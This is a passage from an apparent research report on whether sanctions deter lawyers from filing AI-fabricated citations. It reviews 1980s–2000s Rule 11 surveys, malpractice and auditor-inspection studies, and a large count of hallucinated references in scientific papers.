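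*Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (Hess, 1992) describes two well-known studies from the time that drew on different sets of decisions. Georgene Vairo used reported decisions. A task force led by Stephen Burbank analysed every Rule 11 matter that trial judges in the Third Circuit (Pennsylvania and its neighbours) decided in the year from July 1987. The task force's first recommendation was more research.

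The best evidence on whether misconduct had grown comes from judges. In November 1990 the Center sent a questionnaire to all 751 federal trial judges, and 564 completed it. One question was whether the problem of groundless litigation had changed since 1983.

| Judges' answer | Share of the 455 who gave one |
|---|---|
| It has got worse | 8% |
| It has stayed the same | 43% |
| It has got better | 41% |
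| There has never been a problem | 8% |

Reported sanctions had multiplied, but hardly any judges thought that misconduct had. Their answers make it likely that most of the rise came from stricter enforcement, although they may have remembered 1983 poorly, and some may have taken their own sanctions as proof that things were improving. Judges who had begun to impose sanctions more often usually gave reasons consistent with this, such as pressure from their appeals court or less patience with groundless papers. They did not entirely agree, however, since one common reason was "increased and greater violations".

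Hess followed one court year by year, the federal court in Spokane, Washington.

| Year | Requests for Rule 11 sanctions | Requests that led to a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4 | 0 |
| 1985 | 16 | 1 |
| 1986 | 14 | 2 |
| 1987 | 11 | 4 |
| 1988 | 12 | 1 |
| 1989 | 22 | 2 |
| 1990 | 31 | 9 |

Commentators had predicted that requests for sanctions would level off after about five years, once everyone was used to the rule. In Spokane they levelled off and then more than doubled, although the court received about as many new civil cases in 1990 as in 1988. The court had only three district judges, so much of the jump in sanctions could have come from one judge changing their mind. The plateau in the Charlotin database could turn out to be temporary, as Spokane's was.

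### Whether lawyers did more research

Spokane is also useful because Washington State adopted almost the same rule for its own courts in 1985. State judges enforced it less than federal judges did, at least in 1990. Hess surveyed the city's lawyers that year and compared 41 who worked mainly in federal court with 247 who worked mainly in state court.

| | Federal court | State court |
|---|---|---|
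| Requests for sanctions that judges granted in 1990 | 29% | 8% |
| Lawyers who said the rule made them research the facts more before filing | 71% | 49% |
| Lawyers who said it made them research the law more before filing | 63% | 45% |
| Lawyers who thought it had reduced frivolous suits, defences or motions | 38% | 49% |

Lawyers who faced stricter judges were more likely to report extra research, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. One would expect this pattern if enforcement works. But lawyers who choose federal practice may differ from others in ways unrelated to sanctions, and they had been subject to the rule two years longer. The difference in enforcement was also recent, since federal judges had granted only 13% of requests from 1984 to 1989.

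Nearly half of the solo practitioners reported doing more research, compared with a little over half of the lawyers in firms of more than 20. This is mildly encouraging for the use of sanctions to deter unverified AI output, because most lawyers in the recorded AI cases work alone or in small firms. If the threat of sanctions influenced lawyers only through their employers, the gap should have been much wider. But the comparison includes only 51 solo lawyers and 63 from large firms, and fewer than half of the lawyers Hess wrote to replied.

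Kritzer and Zemans's article, and an earlier one they wrote with Lawrence Marshall, drew on a much larger survey. Tobias (1994), in *Some Realism About Empiricism*, called it the most comprehensive study of Rule 11 ever performed. In spring 1991 the researchers wrote to 4,496 lawyers who had recently handled cases in 11 federal districts, asking what had happened in the previous 12 months, and 75% replied. Kritzer and Zemans analysed the replies of the 2,421 whose federal practice was in just one of those districts.

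| Experience in the past year | Share of lawyers |
|---|---|
| Worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions | 7.7% |
| Worked on a case in which somebody formally proposed sanctions but the judge imposed none | 23.3% |
| Worked on a case in which one side raised Rule 11 with the other outside court | 34.3% |
| Changed course because of Rule 11, although nobody had mentioned it | 29.7% |
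| Turned away a client, or advised against suing or in favour of settling, mainly because of Rule 11 | 18.3% |

The number of lawyers who changed course unprompted was nearly four times the number who had worked on a case with a sanction, some of whom were on the side that won the sanction. This is about the most direct evidence of general deterrence in these studies. However, "changed course" covers decisions as different as doing extra research, dropping a good claim, and filing in state court to avoid the rule.

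Across the survey's 11 districts, the share of lawyers who had changed course tended to be higher where more lawyers had worked on a case with a sanction, with a correlation of about 0.6. In Northern Illinois, which includes Chicago, 11.5% had worked on such a case and 39.5% had changed course, both the highest shares in the survey. In Montana the figures were 3.7% and 22.5%. But big-city districts had more of nearly every kind of Rule 11 activity, so the correlation may mean only that lawyers there had more contentious federal cases. After Kritzer and Zemans adjusted for the type of district, the region and the lawyer's practice, the share who changed course no longer differed significantly between districts.

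Burbank warned against treating extra research as a benefit in itself, since beyond some point it isn't worth the time, especially when so many cases settle. His warning is fair for the open-ended research that the 1983 rule encouraged, but it matters less for fabricated authorities, which a quick search exposes.

### Whether frivolous filings fell

Among the Spokane lawyers, federal lawyers reported more extra research than state lawyers, but fewer of them thought the rule had reduced frivolous papers. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that stricter enforcement produced fewer frivolous papers. Lawyers may have given themselves more credit than they gave their colleagues.

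Federal judges nationwide thought the rule helped somewhat. When asked how well it deterred groundless legal claims in complaints (the papers that start a lawsuit), 9% said it was very effective, 37% moderately effective, and 34% slightly effective, while 15% said it didn't work at all. Only 23% called Rule 11 sanctions a very effective way to manage groundless litigation, compared with about 51% for prompt rulings on motions to dismiss and 40% for early conferences to narrow the issues. A prompt ruling removes the value of a weak claim almost at once, while a sanction may come months later or not at all.

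If mandatory sanctions had been deterring many frivolous papers, the 1993 amendments, which weakened those sanctions, should have led to more of them. In 1995, Shapard, Cort and colleagues surveyed judges for *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11*. Only 9% said that the problem of frivolous papers had grown since the amendments, while 68% saw no change and 14% said that it had shrunk. Even among lawyers who mainly represented defendants, and so had the most reason to complain about baseless lawsuits, 10% said that it had grown and 12% said that it had shrunk.

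Ten years later, *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) presented answers from 278 of 400 judges. The survey covered only cases in which the plaintiff had a lawyer. The most useful answers came from the 128 judges appointed before 1992, who had worked under both versions of Rule 11.

| Change since the 1993 amendments | Larger | Same | Smaller |
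|---|---|---|---|
| Problem of groundless litigation | 7% | 48% | 25% |
| Amount of Rule 11 activity | 5% | 29% | 45% |

The remaining judges could not say or had never seen a problem. So enforcement probably fell a good deal and, as far as judges could tell, misconduct did not rise. One explanation is that compulsory sanctions had deterred little misconduct that discretionary ones would not also deter. Another is that the safe harbor curbed misconduct instead, because lawyers withdrew bad papers before a judge heard about them. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

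The surveys also give a reason to be wary of judges' opinions. In 1990, 80% of federal judges wanted to keep the 1983 rule as it was. In 2005, 87% preferred the 1993 version and only 5% wanted to return to the 1983 version. Experience may have changed their minds, but judges may also tend to approve of whichever rule they are used to.

The 2005 survey was conducted because the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring back mandatory sanctions, though the Senate never voted on it. The bill would also have required a court to suspend for a year any lawyer who had broken Rule 11 three times in that court. Only 11% of judges were sure they had come across such a lawyer, and 48% said their court would need a new database to identify them. Forty percent of judges thought the scheme's costs would outweigh its deterrent value, while 25% thought the reverse. Courts that want to punish repeat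 filers of fabricated authorities more heavily would also have difficulty identifying them, although the Charlotin database now provides some of the necessary records for free.

### Litigation about sanctions

Critics complained that the 1983 rule created "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about sanctions that had little to do with who should win the case. The Federal Judicial Center estimated that Rule 11 would come up in 2% to 3% of civil cases. Judges granted sanctions in about 27% of the rulings the Center examined. Judges never ruled on many other requests for sanctions, often because the case had already ended.

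Most of this effort therefore went into requests that failed. In the 1990 survey, 38% of judges said that at least half of the requests for sanctions were groundless, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Final Report on Rule 11 to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*. Half of the judges thought that Rule 11 made opposing lawyers more hostile to each other. In Spokane, 63% of the federal lawyers agreed that attorneys used the rule to harass and intimidate opponents. When lawyers there sought sanctions over a motion, that motion was most often itself a request for sanctions.

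In the five districts the Center studied, between 70% and 93% of sanctions required a payment to the opponent. The median payment was highest in the District of Columbia, at $3,776, and lowest in Eastern Michigan, at $1,000. Both sums would be worth more than twice as much today. Lawyers could therefore expect to profit from finding an opponent's mistake, which probably made detection more likely but also encouraged weak complaints. Still, 72% of judges thought the rule's benefits outweighed the time it took.

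Sanctions for fabricated authorities should cause fewer pointless disputes, because lawyers can look up whether a case exists. In 1988, two lawyers could argue for weeks over whether a legal theory was reasonable. Most of the time in AI cases goes to finding out who knew what and whether they lied about it.

### Civil rights plaintiffs and the chilling effect

The most serious criticism of the 1983 rule was that it deterred lawyers from bringing legitimate cases. Critics worried most about civil rights plaintiffs, who often need a court to extend existing law. Nelken (1990), in *Has the Chancellor Shot Himself in the Foot*, proposed amending the rule partly to protect them. The Center's figures give some support to both the rule's critics and its defenders.

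| District | Civil rights cases in which Rule 11 came up | Contract cases in which it came up | Sanction rate: civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | Sanction rate: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 6.9% | 3.4% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 3.6% | 3.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 5.6% | 2.6% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 6.3% | 2.4% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 6.7% | 3.4% | 23% | 33% |

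Rule 11 came up more often in civil rights cases than in contract cases, but judges imposed sanctions in a smaller share of rulings on civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers than of rulings on other people. The Center also found that, in four of the five districts, requests did not target these plaintiffs disproportionately. But in Spokane's federal court, civil rights cases not brought by prisoners made up 5% of civil cases and 20% of Rule 11 requests. Judges there granted these requests about as often as any others, but the plaintiff's lawyer has to spend time responding even to a request that fails.

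Thomas Willging, one of the Center's researchers, read the file of every civil rights case with a sanction in the five districts. He concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. Most of the sanctions were for inadequate legal research. Willging found the arguments most persuasive in two cases. In one of them, a Texas lawyer challenged a state law that let legislators postpone court hearings. The lawyer had missed an appeals court decision that required the plaintiff to go through the state courts first, and the judge ordered payment of $1,500. The lawyer's mistake resembles those in AI cases, where a search of the relevant precedents would also have exposed the problem.

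Judges saw little harm, and only 5% of the 503 who answered thought the rule had impeded the development of the law. But judges never see the lawsuits that lawyers decline to file for fear of sanctions, so lawyers are the better source on this question. Besides the 18.3% in the national survey who had turned away or discouraged clients, 23% of Spokane's federal lawyers said that fear of sanctions had led them to leave out a claim or defence with merit. A quarter had become less willing to bring civil rights claims. These lawyers may have exaggerated because they disliked the rule, or rated the cases they dropped more highly than a judge would have. Even so, the threat of sanctions seems to have deterred some legitimate work along with the frivolous.

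Requiring lawyers to cite only real cases should have no such effect, because it doesn't rule out any argument. Requiring them to describe those cases correctly is riskier, since an unsympathetic judge could see a creative reading of a precedent as a misstatement.

The rule was harder on plaintiffs in general. In the five districts, they were the target of 52% to 72% of requests for sanctions and 61% to 81% of sanctions. Plaintiffs' lawyers also filed most of the errors in Pfefferkorn's AI cases, so the imbalance there may have less to do with AI than it seems. The causes could still differ, because requests in the 1980s most often targeted complaints, which only plaintiffs file, while most fabricated authorities presumably appear in briefs and motions, which both sides file.

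### How much of this applies to AI

The rise in recorded Rule 11 violations after 1983 is the closest precedent for today's growing count of AI cases. It shows that recorded violations can multiply while most judges see no increase in misconduct, but it doesn't show that this happened with AI. The surge in the 1980s followed a change in the law, whereas Rule 11 has kept its present wording since 2007 and the technology changed in 2022. Lawyers could hardly have filed AI-generated citations before they had chatbots, so the first part of the increase must reflect new misconduct. The precedent is more relevant to the growth since 2025, when judges and opponents knew what to look for.

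Deterrence should work better against fabricated authorities than it did against frivolous arguments, because lawyers can more easily predict what a judge will decide. In the Arizona federal court of the late 1980s, one judge imposed sanctions in 57% of Rule 11 rulings and another in none, but no judge will conclude that a fabricated case such as *Varghese* is real. Judges found a Rule 11 violation worth punishing in 43 of the 50 AI rulings that Rodriguez collected (86%), compared with 27% in the Center's study. This comparison overstates the difference, since judges themselves initiated all 50 proceedings and would seldom do so on weak evidence, while many of the older rulings were on hopeless requests from opponents.

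The safe harbor, by contrast, weakens the incentive to check, because a lawyer can leave the checking to the opponent and withdraw the brief if a motion arrives. In the worked example from the discussion of deterrence theory, checking was worthwhile only if being caught cost a lawyer about $14,200 on top of any court-ordered payment. If half of the lawyers who are caught could withdraw quietly and lose nothing, that figure would rise to about $29,200 for the others.

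Judges began only about 5% of Rule 11 matters in the Center's five districts before the safe harbor, but all of those in Rodriguez's study after it. Some opponents in AI cases may have served a motion, after which the lawyer quietly withdrew the paper. Others may not have served one because they can no longer count on recovering their fees, or may have told the judge about the fake cases without asking for sanctions. Judges can still act on their own, so the effect of the safe harbor depends on how often they hear about withdrawn papers.

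Almost all the evidence about behaviour in these studies comes from what lawyers and judges said. Lawyers had an obvious reason to say they had become more careful, and judges could only guess how much research lay behind a brief. The researchers counted requests and rulings directly, but none seems to have had readers grade the legal research in a random sample of papers from before and after 1983 without knowing the dates. That would have been slow and open to argument, because reasonable lawyers disagree about what is frivolous. Two people checking whether a cited case exists, however, should nearly always reach the same answer.

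## Studies of liability in medicine and auditing

The Rule 11 studies relied mostly on surveys, but researchers in medicine and auditing have examined the work itself, using hospital records and audit reports. Doctors and auditors are reasonably similar to lawyers for this purpose. They are skilled, they can lose their licences, others rely on their work without being able to check it, and their errors are more often careless than dishonest. The law on who can sue or inspect them has also changed in some places and not in others, which gives researchers the comparison groups that are missing for AI orders.

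### Patients who cannot sue

Under US federal law, people on active military duty cannot sue over negligent care by military doctors on a base. Their relatives and military retirees can sue over care in the same hospitals, and all of them can sue if a civilian hospital treats them under contract. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to study how doctors treat patients who cannot sue. They analysed the hospital stays of people insured by the military between 2003 and 2013, a population of nearly 12 million, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

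Base hospitals may differ from civilian ones in many ways besides liability. Frakes and Gruber therefore measured the difference between the care that active-duty patients received on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for relatives and retirees, who could sue in both places. They also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients into civilian care and so gave them the right to sue.

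Frakes and Gruber used two methods, and both showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. These patients had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to these patients, though they call their evidence suggestive. The results might not hold elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely to be salaried and active-duty patients are unusually healthy.

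The threat of lawsuits changed what doctors did, but the extra tests don't seem to have helped anybody. The change in effort is the more relevant finding for lawyers, because opening a cited case always shows whether it exists, while an extra scan may reveal nothing useful.

The design could also miss benefits shared by both groups. A base hospital presumably uses the same routines for all patients when preventing infections or counting surgical instruments. If the relatives' right to sue makes the hospital improve those routines, active-duty patients benefit too, and subtracting one group's difference from the other's removes the effect.

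### States that capped damages

Many states limit what injured patients can recover for pain and suffering and other noneconomic losses. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable harm in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps. According to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), the study used hospital data from 31 states and compared the change in the five that introduced a cap with the change in the other 26. It combined 22 measures of patient safety because each kind of accident is too rare to be informative by itself.

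After the caps, malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31% and adverse events rose by 16%. If these findings are right, weaker liability made hospital care noticeably less safe. Needleman considers this the study most likely to detect any deterrence, because it is large and follows the same states before and after the caps.

But the effect is surprisingly large given that insurers pay most malpractice awards, so the caps saved doctors themselves little. All five states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) also adopted their caps between 2003 and 2005, and something else may have changed in their hospitals around then. Zabinski and Black conceded this in an early draft, according to Jotwell's *Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015).

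In the same draft, they found that care got worse gradually and that the additional mistakes were usually not fatal. A study that looked only at deaths, or only at the first year after a cap, would have missed this decline. Studies of AI orders could also miss effects if they end too soon, since firms may take a while to tighten or relax their checks.

### What 37 studies found

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, JAMA, 2020) reviews 37 American studies that compared the quality of care under higher and lower liability. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table below.

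| Outcome | Studies | No sign that liability improved care | At least limited signs that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as accidents in surgery | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even the findings in the right-hand column are weaker than they look. One of the childbirth studies tested 23 statistical models and found a significant effect in only two. The main exception in the review was a working paper by Zabinski and Black. In it, 62 of 93 models of nonfatal accidents outside childbirth showed more harm after damages caps, but only four of 18 models of deaths did. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care.

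This conclusion is about more liability versus less. Only the military study had patients with no right to sue, so the other 36 studies cannot show what would happen if doctors faced no lawsuits. Similarly, a finding that $5,000 fines for lawyers work no better than $2,000 fines would not show whether fines work at all.

The review may understate deterrence for two reasons. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, note that 21 of the studies measured liability partly by the number or cost of claims, or by insurance premiums. Bad care leads to claims, so a state with careless doctors can have many lawsuits and poor results even if the lawsuits make its doctors more careful. They also suspect that the review biased its findings towards no effect by grouping subtle legal changes, which many doctors never hear about, with other measures of risk.

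Needleman objects that a small study of rare accidents can easily miss a real effect, and says that in all but one of the studies of legal reforms, the estimates pointed towards worse care when liability fell. That is hard to reconcile with the review, which reports at least two such studies with significant results in the opposite direction. One found fewer accidental deaths after two of the six reforms it tested, and the other found fewer preventable birth complications after a reform that limited what each defendant had to pay.

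In the latest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) cover more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps on noneconomic damages reduce doctors' malpractice risk, generally without worse results for patients. A hospital association paid for the work, but their account of the individual studies seems fair. They report that Zabinski and Black found more nonfatal harm and that another study found more deaths from medical complications. They also warn that a null result can mean either no effect or an estimate too imprecise to show one.

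### Why the medical studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Many patients who die in hospital would have died even with perfect care, so a small decline in carefulness would barely change death rates. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Frakes and Gruber also looked at patient-safety events and found no increase.

The legal changes also differed. Full immunity is a much bigger change than a cap on one part of the damages, so one would expect it to lead to more harm, yet the research on caps found more. Perhaps the military has other ways to keep its doctors careful, or shared hospital routines hid the effect. The rise in harm in the five states may also have had little to do with the caps.

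Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no decline in quality after states capped damages, but some evidence that quality improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement occurred in areas where care had been relatively poor. So the law may influence professionals more through the standard it sets than through the damages they face. That is mildly encouraging for rules like Florida's, which explicitly require every cited authority to exist.

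Comparing states also cannot show how fear of lawsuits affects the care doctors give if doctors are almost equally afraid everywhere. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* reports that 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensive medicine (ordering care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits), compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest risk.

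### What insurance does to the penalty

In Shavell's model, people minimise $x + q(x)H$, the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. If an insurer pays a share $c$ of the harm $H$, this becomes

$$x + q(x)\,[(1-c)H + R],$$

where $R$ stands for losses that insurance doesn't cover, such as stress, lost time and damage to the doctor's reputation. Most doctors have good insurance and awards rarely exceed its limits, so $c$ is close to 1 and $H$ almost disappears. A cap that lowers $H$ should then make little difference to an individual doctor.

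An insurer could restore the incentive by charging careless doctors more, as car insurers do with drivers. Malpractice insurers mostly don't, because any one doctor has too few claims to estimate the risk reliably. *Should medical professional liability insurance be experience rated* (1990), a study of paid claims in New York State, found that linking premiums to past claims would impose large penalties on doctors and charge different premiums to doctors with the same true risk. Rolph (1991) called the idea "Only a Modest Deterrent" in the subtitle of *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*.

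Many hospitals insure themselves or pay premiums that rise with their claims, so they bear more of the cost of an accident than doctors do. If caps on damages did make care less safe, it seems more likely that hospitals were spending less on safety than that doctors were being less careful.

Lawyers also have malpractice insurance, but it mainly covers claims by clients and typically excludes fines and other sanctions. A lawyer who personally pays a $3,000 fine may therefore lose more money than a doctor whose insurer pays $300,000. This makes the weak results in medicine a poor guide to the effect of court fines, though a better guide to the effect of malpractice suits against lawyers. Employers can also weaken the effect of a fine by paying it for the lawyer.

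### A few doctors, many claims

In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, Studdert, Bismark, Mello and colleagues (2016) analysed 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 American doctors from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all practising doctors accounted for 32% of the claims. Doctors with two paid claims were about twice as likely to have another as doctors with one, according to The Hospitalist. Neurosurgeons were also about twice as likely to have another as doctors in internal medicine, so some doctors may have repeat claims because they work in riskier specialties.

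Some concentration of claims is unavoidable when most doctors have none, so doctors differ in risk less than the 1% figure suggests. If claims were distributed purely at random among a hypothetical one million practising doctors, the 1% with the most claims would still account for about 18% of the total. The actual share is well above that, which indicates that doctors do differ in risk.

For penalties, the number of claims that come after a doctor's first matters more. If every doctor in the data had stopped practising after one paid claim, at most 12,327 of the claims, or 19%, would have been avoided. The true figure is probably lower, because a claim can take years to settle and the doctor may have made the next mistake in the meantime. Only seven of Pfefferkorn's 114 AI cases were a lawyer's second or later appearance, which is a smaller share than in the medical data. Harsher treatment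 of repeat offenders could protect their future clients and opponents, but most cases involve people with no record, and only general deterrence or prevention can stop those cases.

Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016) quotes Studdert's suggestion that it may be possible to identify high-risk doctors early. A hospital could then supervise or retrain them before the next injury. Courts could similarly require a sanctioned lawyer to certify every citation for a year, which would not burden careful lawyers.

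There is very little evidence on whether being sued makes a doctor more careful. Mello and colleagues describe a study of emergency doctors whose patient-satisfaction scores rose by about 6.5 percentile points after they were sued, but this may reflect a friendlier manner rather than safer care. An older study of obstetricians found no link between past claims against them and the quality of their care.

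### Inspecting auditors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must have an outside auditor examine their accounts. Investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 auditors have also faced routine inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients annually and smaller firms every three years.

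Lawsuits usually follow a loss, but inspectors can review an audit that nobody has complained about. As the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia points out, the PCAOB can criticise poor work even when the client's accounts contain no misstatements. Courts rarely inspect how lawyers check their citations in this way, so a lawyer who files unchecked AI output that happens to be correct is unlikely to be sanctioned.

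The conference paper *Blind Spots* explains that the effect of inspection is difficult to measure within the United States because inspection covers every auditor of a public company and began alongside other reforms. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, instead compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments did not allow it. Auditors whom it could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less. Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups before inspections began.

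Both groups audited companies listed in the US, so both presumably faced some risk of American lawsuits. Inspection seems to have improved audits beyond any effect of that risk. However, the two effects are hard to separate, because a government that keeps out American inspectors may also make its auditors harder to sue.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how auditors responded to criticism. Auditors of public companies must test their clients' internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, and give an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness. Such opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and regulators suspected that auditors were missing problems. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on this part of the audit.

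For each audit firm, DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of inspected audits in which inspectors had found fault with the work on controls. They then looked at the firm's later opinions, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm at the 10th percentile of criticism and 5.2% for a firm at the 90th.

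Several findings count against the idea that auditors issued more adverse opinions just to protect themselves, much as doctors order extra tests. After critical inspections, firms became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were in fact wrong. Large firms' fees rose, which suggests that they were doing more work. Inspectors also check whether the auditor tested the controls properly, so an adverse opinion without testing would not satisfy them. As with AI citations, the usual problem was skipped checks. Inspectors found inadequate testing in 17% of inspected audits, while in only 2% had the auditor misjudged a weakness it had already found.

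The evidence is limited because the PCAOB does not choose audits at random and DeFond and Lennox had no uninspected American firms for comparison. They also mention an earlier study that found no significant link between inspectors' criticism of going-concern work (judging whether a client can stay in business) and small firms' later opinions, although inspectors rarely raised that issue.

This evidence does not show that fines on auditors work. The PCAOB can punish firms and individuals, and fear of punishment may be part of why they respond to inspectors, but neither Lamoreaux nor DeFond and Lennox separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the inspections themselves. The pressure on auditors seems to come largely from inside the firm. Auditors told interviewers that a bad inspection hurt their pay and promotion prospects, while their clients took little interest in the reports.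 American audit firms also did not lose significant market share after bad reports.

Inspection may also improve work that the inspectors have no power over. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff describes better reporting by foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected, although no American regulator supervised the companies themselves. An audit firm that improves its procedures apparently uses them for other clients too. If law firms behave the same way, one strict court could improve the briefs they file in other courts.

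### How far the comparison with lawyers goes

| | Doctors | Auditors | Lawyers who cite fabricated authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 2% of negligently injured patients sue | Inspectors select files, and investors may sue after a loss | Opponents and judges can look up any citation, but often may not |
| Insurance | Pays almost all damages | Cannot protect an auditor's pay or promotion after a bad inspection | Typically excludes fines and sanctions |
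| Penalty | Large payments, stress, harm to reputation | Published criticism, career damage, possible sanctions | Median payment of $3,000 where there is one, publicity, occasional suspension |
| Firm's responsibility | Patients can often sue the hospital as well | Inspectors report on the firm as a whole | The firm can share liability, but judges have spared firms with sensible policies |
| Proof | Experts argue over what good care was and what caused the injury | Inspectors look for evidence of the work in the audit file | Quick for an invented case, harder for a misused one |

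Medicine gives a pessimistic picture of how well sanctions can deter fabricated citations. 98% of negligently injured patients never sue, and one in six with a good claim gets nothing, according to Jotwell, so fewer than 2% of negligent injuries lead to a payment. Some invalid claims succeed, and *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that patients may sue simply to find out whether anyone was negligent. Sage and Underhill argue that liability will not improve doctors' behaviour unless doctors believe that good care protects them from lawsuits. Many doctors have reason to doubt that it does, whereas lawyers who open every case they cite can be almost certain that nobody will sanction them for inventing one.

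Some medical errors are also momentary lapses, which no threat can prevent because the doctor never decides to take the risk. A surgeon's slip does harm immediately, but someone can spend an hour checking a brief's citations before it is filed. The threat of sanctions is therefore more likely to prevent errors in law, at least when the lawyer has left enough time for checking.

The case for holding organisations responsible applies better to law. Mello and colleagues, as well as Sage and Underhill, favour making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, the main target of malpractice claims. Hospitals face claims often enough to learn from them and can change procedures that no single doctor controls. The auditing evidence is consistent with this, since criticism of some of a firm's audits was followed by changes across its other clients. A large law firm could respond similarly if judges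 sanctioned the firm itself.

Solo lawyers have no organisation that could be held responsible, and those on fixed fees would probably struggle to charge clients for better checking. In auditing, fees rose significantly after critical inspections only at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. DeFond and Lennox suggest that small firms' clients may have been unwilling to pay for extra work.

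## Fabricated references in scientific papers

Scientists use the same chatbots as lawyers, and some use them without checking the output and publish fabricated references, which cite papers that do not exist. Scientists face different penalties. No judge fines them, and no opponent gains by finding the error. Fabricated references are easier to measure in science than in court, because researchers can download millions of papers and look up most of the works cited. Researchers can then count fabrications that nobody had noticed, which the Charlotin database leaves out.

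### References that match no known work

The largest such count is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, released by Yin and five colleagues in May 2026, which covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. It counts references that match no known work and measures how far that count rose above its level before ChatGPT. The team did not try to decide whether each reference was fabricated.

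1. Software extracts the title of each cited work. References without a title, 18.2% of the total, drop out.
2. A program looks for each title in two large open indexes of research, allowing for small differences in spelling. It finds 95.1% of them.
3. A language model removes items that are not academic works, such as news articles, and re-reads titles that the software garbled. After a second search, 1.54% remain unmatched.
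4. The program searches Google Scholar for the rest. If a title turns up only in other papers' reference lists, it needs at least three mentions to count as real, because Google Scholar can pick up a fabricated title from the paper that invented it.

Some real works still match nothing, for example because the software misread their titles. Their share was fairly steady until late 2022, so the team treats it as the normal error rate. If $u_t$ is the unmatched share in month $t$ and $R_t$ the number of references that month, the estimated number of hallucinated references is roughly

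$$N_t = R_t \times (u_t - u_{\text{Nov 2022}}).$$

If 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% are unmatched now, then 700 of every 100,000 references match nothing and about 400 of those are hallucinated, though the method cannot identify which ones. The actual calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences people cite.

It predicts that a hand check in this example should find that 57% of unmatched references are fabricated. Eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each collection without using AI tools. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes the results as broadly consistent with the predictions.

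The papers came from three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

| Collection | Papers examined | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
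| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number appears to be scaled up from the sample to the whole collection. The team estimates 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, projecting the last four months from the earlier trend. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and the rate was still climbing when the data ended.

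Social scientists and computer scientists had the highest rates of hallucinated references. Within arXiv, subfields that seemed to use more AI in their writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). Senior authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, but by 2025 they were publishing at about the same pace. Rates were higher for solo authors and small teams. Co-authors may catch each other's errors, though large teams probably differ from small ones in other ways.

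Existing checks removed few of the fabricated references. arXiv's moderators screen papers without fully reviewing them. The papers they rejected had an unusually high rate of hallucinated references, but the team estimates that 78.8% of such references still got through. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their hallucinated references remained, even though reviewers, editors and the authors had another chance to remove them.

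The estimates depend on the normal error rate having stayed constant, which it may not have. The newest papers cite very recent work, which the indexes may not have listed yet when the team searched them. The Google Scholar step should find most of this work, but even a few misses could matter when the whole excess is 0.39%.

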